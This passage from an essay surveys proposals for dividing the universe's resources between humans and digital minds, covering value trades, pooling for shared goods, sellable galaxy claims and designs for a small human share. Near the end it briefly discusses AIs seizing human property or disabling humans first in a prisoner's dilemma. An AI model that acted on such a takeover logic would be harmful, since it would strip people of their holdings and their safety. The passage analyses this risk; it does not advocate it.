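A few people might refuse any compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all matter, half of it would be worth (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4 to them, but a 50% chance of getting all of it would be worth *M*²/2, so they would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. He also notes that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, but that they may accept something else sacred in exchange. For example, a church might be insulted by an offer to buy its galaxies but give them up for the freedom to preach to digital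 minds.

### When both sides have linear aims

Suppose two people with linear aims own a galaxy each. One wants as much bliss as possible and the other as much wisdom. Without a deal, each gets the value of only one galaxy. They could instead fill both galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. At most, each person would then get the value of two galaxies, even if the result were perfect by both standards. Forethought points out in its essay on moral public goods that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different value systems, which probably doesn't exist.

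Similar aims don't necessarily make trade easier. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

The twofold limit on gains applies to parties with equal holdings. If humans held a 0.01% share, using a perfect hybrid good everywhere would give them 10,000 times as much as they could get alone, but digital minds would gain only about 0.01%. Digital minds would refuse to use it everywhere if it were even slightly worse for them than what they would otherwise do, though they might still agree to use it in part of their territory.

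Let *h* be the human share, and suppose the hybrid good is ideal for humans but loses digital minds a fraction *c* of the value they could have got from the same resources. If humans use their whole share for it, digital minds gain (1 − *c*)*h*. In return, they can convert an amount *x* of their own resources without ending up worse off, as long as

*cx* ≤ (1 − *c*)*h*.

At most, then, the hybrid good fills *h* + *x* = *h*/*c* of the universe. If digital minds lose 1% of the value wherever they accept the hybrid good, humans could have it in 1% of the universe, which is a hundred times their own share. If digital minds lose half the value, humans could only double their share. These are upper limits because digital minds gain nothing from the deal at that point.

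This kind of trade could help someone who wants as many humanlike lives as possible, if digital minds value such lives nearly as much as other lives. It wouldn't help a collector who wants to own the galaxies.

### Paying for something that everyone wants a little

Larger gains are possible if many people share an aim, even if each person holds it only weakly. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants that poverty to end benefits when it does, no matter who pays, so each person would rather that others paid.

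Forethought's example of people who divide their money between comforts and simulated copies of themselves also includes a third option, a good that everybody values slightly, such as new civilizations of flourishing people. Nobody values anyone else's copies. There are ten billion people with $10,000 each, and each person's utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is what they spend on comforts, *y* is what they spend on copies, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

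A person acting alone gets 0.025 from another dollar of copies and only 5 × 10⁻¹² from another dollar of the shared good, so they buy none of the shared good and still spend $400 on comforts and $9,600 on copies.

Suppose everyone agrees to spend the same amount on the shared good. Each dollar a person gives up then brings ten billion dollars of spending on that good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to them. This is twice the value of a dollar of copies, so nobody buys copies. It also exceeds the value of another dollar of comforts, 1/(2√*x*), once *x* is above 100. Each person therefore spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the shared good. Without anyone becoming less selfish, each person's utility rises from 20 + 240 = 260 to 10 + 495 = 505.

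Each person in the model values a dollar of copies five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so the agreement wouldn't be worth making with fewer than five billion people. A single ruler with all the money would spend everything beyond the first $400 on copies. But if a million people valued their own copies only a thousand times as much as the shared good, pooling everything would make each of them a thousand times better off. Forethought tentatively finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible.

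At those ratios, pooling could make up for much of what people lose under policy C, in which humans get the small share. Suppose eight billion people have linear aims and value a private good a million times as much as a shared one. Pooling gives each of them 8,000 times as much value, while policy C gives them a ten-thousandth of the resources. Policy C with pooling would be worth 80% as much to them as policy A without it. At a ratio of 4,000 to one, it would be worth 200 times as much. A larger share would still be better, because pooling would help under policy A too, but whether humans cooperate could matter more than whether they get 0.01% or 100% of the resources.

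### Which aims could people pool?

Human expansion is well suited to pooling, because each settlement, no matter who founds it, can satisfy everyone who wants humans to live around as many stars as possible. Great projects also suit pooling, since a thousand physicists can share the results from one accelerator. Fedorov's common task of raising the dead is a shared good almost by definition, at least among people who want their ancestors back.

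Descendants are more like the copies in the model, because nobody else wants a particular person's line to grow. Families mix over many generations, so people who want many descendants have some reason to pay for a larger humanity, but they would probably rather pay for their own children. The wish to outdo other people is the hardest to pool, because one person can satisfy it only if others don't.

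Religious people might pool their resources with fellow believers rather than with humanity as a whole. Forethought gives a similar example of a nationalist who values a unit of spending at 1 if it goes to copies of himself, 0.01 if it goes to his nation, and 0.0001 if it goes to a good that everyone shares. Pooling with one billion fellow nationalists for the nation is worth 10 million to him per unit he gives up, while pooling with all ten billion people for the universal good is worth only one million. If believers pool for their church in the same way, the resources may go to shrines instead of anything that most of humanity wants.

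Digital minds could help fund an aim if they shared it even slightly. They might well be curious about physics, and a joint accelerator could use up to 10,000 times as much material as one that humans built alone. They could also help prevent suffering or create good lives of many kinds. Total utilitarians have an impersonal aim, and digital minds would be doing much of what it calls for anyway.

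Digital minds have less reason to fund more biological humans. Forethought worries that people who coordinate only with other humans might fund societies of happy humans, even if other minds could get more joy from the same resources. That is a drawback for anyone who counts every mind equally, but people who count only human lives would want it.

### Why pooling might fail

In the model, each person would prefer everyone else to pay for the shared good while they kept buying copies. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs removes this temptation, but one stubborn or confused person can then block it. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each person may hope to be among the 10% who don't.

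Forethought calculated how often such contracts would succeed. The chance is about 33% with 1,000 people who each value the shared good 1% as much as their own. It falls to about 0.001% with 100 million people who each value it 0.001% as much, even though everyone who signed would pay $1 and get $900 of value. Better technology may not solve the problem, because someone who could change their own values might stop caring about the shared good before the organizers arrived, to avoid being asked to pay.

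Forethought therefore favors a government that can tax people and let them vote on what to fund, with power spread widely. Humans could set this up within their own share. For goods that digital minds also want, the two groups would need a joint authority, in which humans would be a tiny minority.

Cooperation might also be possible without any authority. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that if the universe is big enough, many distant beings make decisions in much the same way as we do. A person's choice about whether to pay for a shared good is then evidence that all of those beings choose the same, so nobody can free-ride by keeping their money while the others pay. The gains could be enormous even for a group with a tiny share. But they depend on a disputed theory of decision-making and on how closely the decisions match, and Forethought's writers disagree about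 the size of the effect.

People who pool their resources for one cause may also be easier to threaten. If a billion people have paid for human settlements across a galaxy, anyone able to ruin those settlements can use that threat to bargain with them. Forethought doesn't expect this risk to outweigh the benefits for most people, though it might for those who care mainly about preventing terrible outcomes. It seems greater for humans living beside far more powerful neighbors.

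Pooling also achieves little if people give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes regardless of what that money buys. If the fraction were 6%, the common fund would contain only 6% of the human share, rather than the 99% that people contribute in the model.

### Trading nearby stars for distant ones

People with linear aims can also gain by accepting distance and risk that others dislike. Suppose there is a 90% chance that aliens have settled some far-off region. Someone with 10,000 safe stars near Earth could exchange them for claims to 200,000 stars in that region. They would have 20,000 stars on average, so a person with a linear aim should accept the trade, and a person who wants a secure home should be happy to give up the distant claims for the nearby stars.

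The buyer would have a 90% chance of ending up with nothing if all the claims were in one region. Spreading them over 100 regions with independent risks would reduce that chance to about one in 38,000 without changing the average amount the buyer ends up with.

Impatience could produce even better bargains. A person who discounts the future by only a thousandth of 1% per year would value a star in the Andromeda galaxy, at least 2.5 million years' travel away, at about one 70-billionth of a star that they could use now. Digital minds might be especially impatient, because the voyage would seem to last at least 2.5 billion years to one that runs 1,000 times faster than a human.

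But the price of distant stars depends on the most patient bidders, and some of those would probably be digital minds with linear aims. They would have far more to spend than humans, who might find few bargains. The trade would also be bad for people who want their family to grow fast over the next million years or who want to stay in touch with home.

Someone must also make sure both sides keep their promises. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use some of his resources to create pleasure, which Andy wants, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running Earl look much like computers running anything else. Even if Earl could detect cheating, the news would take two million years to reach him, and he would have kept his side of the bargain all that time.

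As a remedy, Forethought suggests that every ship leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian, powerful enough to enforce a short list of rules wherever the passengers settle. The guardians could also enforce contracts and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. The dangers are that a bad rule could last forever, a single fault could affect every colony, and the guardians would have to watch people closely. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without very strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the agreed rules.

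Tomasik suggests agreeing on as much as possible before the first ships leave. The parties could divide the territory, or choose a mixture of projects that every ship would carry wherever it went. A shared mixture would remove the incentive to grab more than one's share, but the agreement would last only if the settlers' values didn't drift over billions of years.

### Claims to galaxies that people can sell

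The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The epilogue and a supplement discuss how to divide up space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the authors kept this discussion out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would find galaxy auctions too strange.

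In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and may sell them for assets on Earth. Someone with a linear aim could then buy claims from people who have no plans for them. But this would also let those who were rich before superintelligence arrived end up with most of the universe.

Critics object that this would make an accident of timing permanent. They argue that it would affect how long people live rather than what luxuries they have, because energy will eventually run out and a person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. They also point to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many citizens sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few people soon controlled much of the economy.

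One proposal is to forbid people from selling their claims, as the law forbids them from selling their organs. This would protect people from bad deals, but it would also prevent the trades that help linear aims most. A compromise would be to let people sell only what they don't need for a very long and good life.

Another proposal is to allocate only the space within 1,000 light years at first and leave each further shell to later generations. The first round would cover less than one part in 10²¹ of the reachable volume, so nearly all of it would remain unallocated. This approach would suit people who expect their values to change. But the rules would have to stop groups from multiplying just before each round.

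A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell their claims. If everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the commenter argues, all the money on Earth might not buy out more than a small minority. Some would keep their claims for religious reasons, or because they wanted new forms of life to worship them. The commenter seems right about people who have plans for their galaxies. But someone who never expects to use a galaxy might sell it for the price of a car, and the Russian example suggests that many would.

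The same commenter is uneasy about religious fundamentalists owning large parts of the universe, even under the scenario's rules against slavery and torture. Another replies that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than fighting over religion, and that beliefs would change over thousands of years anyway. A third points out that the beliefs might not change if believers could tell an AI to keep them faithful. If residents had no right to leave, a founder could then use a small share to pursue an endless mission that harms everyone born into it.

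### Would property survive?

All of these trades assume that powerful beings would respect human property. *Dos Capital* lists this among the unstated assumptions behind the idea of owning galaxies, along with the idea that humans, not AIs, will hold most of the capital. Sceptics say that property has always depended on somebody's power to defend it; the Spanish, for example, took the Aztecs' gold.

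*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that markets would still allocate goods efficiently and encourage innovation in the far future, and that democracies could still pay for public goods and redistribute wealth peacefully. These are good reasons to want property and democracy to last, but they don't show that a much stronger party would have to respect either.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that humans and AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, they would benefit from continued trade and have something to lose in a conflict.

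The small size of the human share also helps protect it, because digital minds would increase their holdings by only about 0.01% by taking it. If they relied on the same laws to protect their property from each other, even a slight loss of trust could lose them more than they gained. But they might be able to respect each other's property and still make an exception for humans. That possibility threatens everything humans own under policy C, and human trades in distant stars would be worthless without some solution to it.

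### Four ways to design the human share

The designs below differ in how the human share responds to growth, and in whether humans have any influence beyond it.

| Design | Aims it serves well | Aims it serves badly | Cost to digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction, 0.01% | Comfort, great projects, a lasting family line, an open frontier | As many human lives or stars as possible | 0.01% |
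| A fixed amount, such as the Milky Way | Comfort, safety, raising the dead | Anything that always needs new territory | About one part in 20 billion |
| A fraction that rises with human numbers | Many descendants, as many human lives as possible | Aims of people who don't want a larger population | 0.01% at first, possibly almost everything later |
| A small share and a say in how digital minds use theirs | Impersonal aims, humanlike lives, missions that need access to minds | Owning galaxies, having one's own descendants | 0.01%, plus the value lost by using resources as agreed |

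A fixed fraction and a fixed amount also divide the risk differently. Suppose digital minds promised humans 10¹⁶ stars. That would be 1% of the total if only 10¹⁸ stars are within reach, but 0.0001% if there are 10²². Humans would know what they were getting, and digital minds would bear the risk. With a fraction, both sides would get less if fewer stars were within reach than expected. People who want security should prefer the fixed amount, if it is large enough, and people with linear aims should usually prefer the fraction.

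A share that rises with the human population would come closest to satisfying someone who wants as many human lives as possible, but it would also be by far the most dangerous for digital minds. If the share rose in proportion to the population, and the population doubled every 20 years, humans would be entitled to everything in about 270 years. Digital minds could hardly agree to this without limits on human births, and they could fairly demand the same rule for their own, much faster reproduction.

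A gentler rule might add 0.01 percentage points to humanity's share each time the population doubles. After thirteen doublings, humans would have 0.14% of all resources, but with 8,192 times as many people, each person would have less than a five-hundredth of what people had at the start. That would satisfy someone who cares only about the number of lives, as long as those lives were still good. Most other people would see their own share shrink because their neighbors had large families.

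The fourth design could do more for some linear aims than a much larger share. Suppose digital minds agreed to use 1% of all resources for humanlike lives, which they valued half as much as whatever they would otherwise have created. They would lose 0.5% of the value they could have had, whereas they might lose the full 1% if they gave those resources to humans outright. If they valued humanlike lives 99% as much, they would lose only 0.01%, the same as they would lose by giving humans the small share. In either case, people who want as many humanlike lives as possible would get a hundred times as many as the small share could provide.

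Other commitments would require even less from digital minds. They could let missionaries speak to anyone willing to listen, share what they learned about physics, and ban the creation of miserable minds. Each would serve an aim that giving humanity more galaxies would serve poorly or not at all.

If every mind had one vote, digital minds would always outvote humans and could ban things that only humans value. If humans could instead veto anything digital minds did, they could hold up projects across the universe until someone paid them to stop. A short list of commitments, agreed before expansion begins, would avoid both problems. Digital minds would probably want commitments in return, such as a ban on mistreating digital minds within the human share.

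People could combine this with a fixed fraction that nobody could sell, including Earth and enough nearby stars for everyone to live well. Those with larger ambitions could trade the rest. The least satisfied would be people who want as many descendants as possible, who value only biological human lives, or who want humans to be ahead of digital minds. For them, digital minds could do little with their own resources that would substitute for handing them over.
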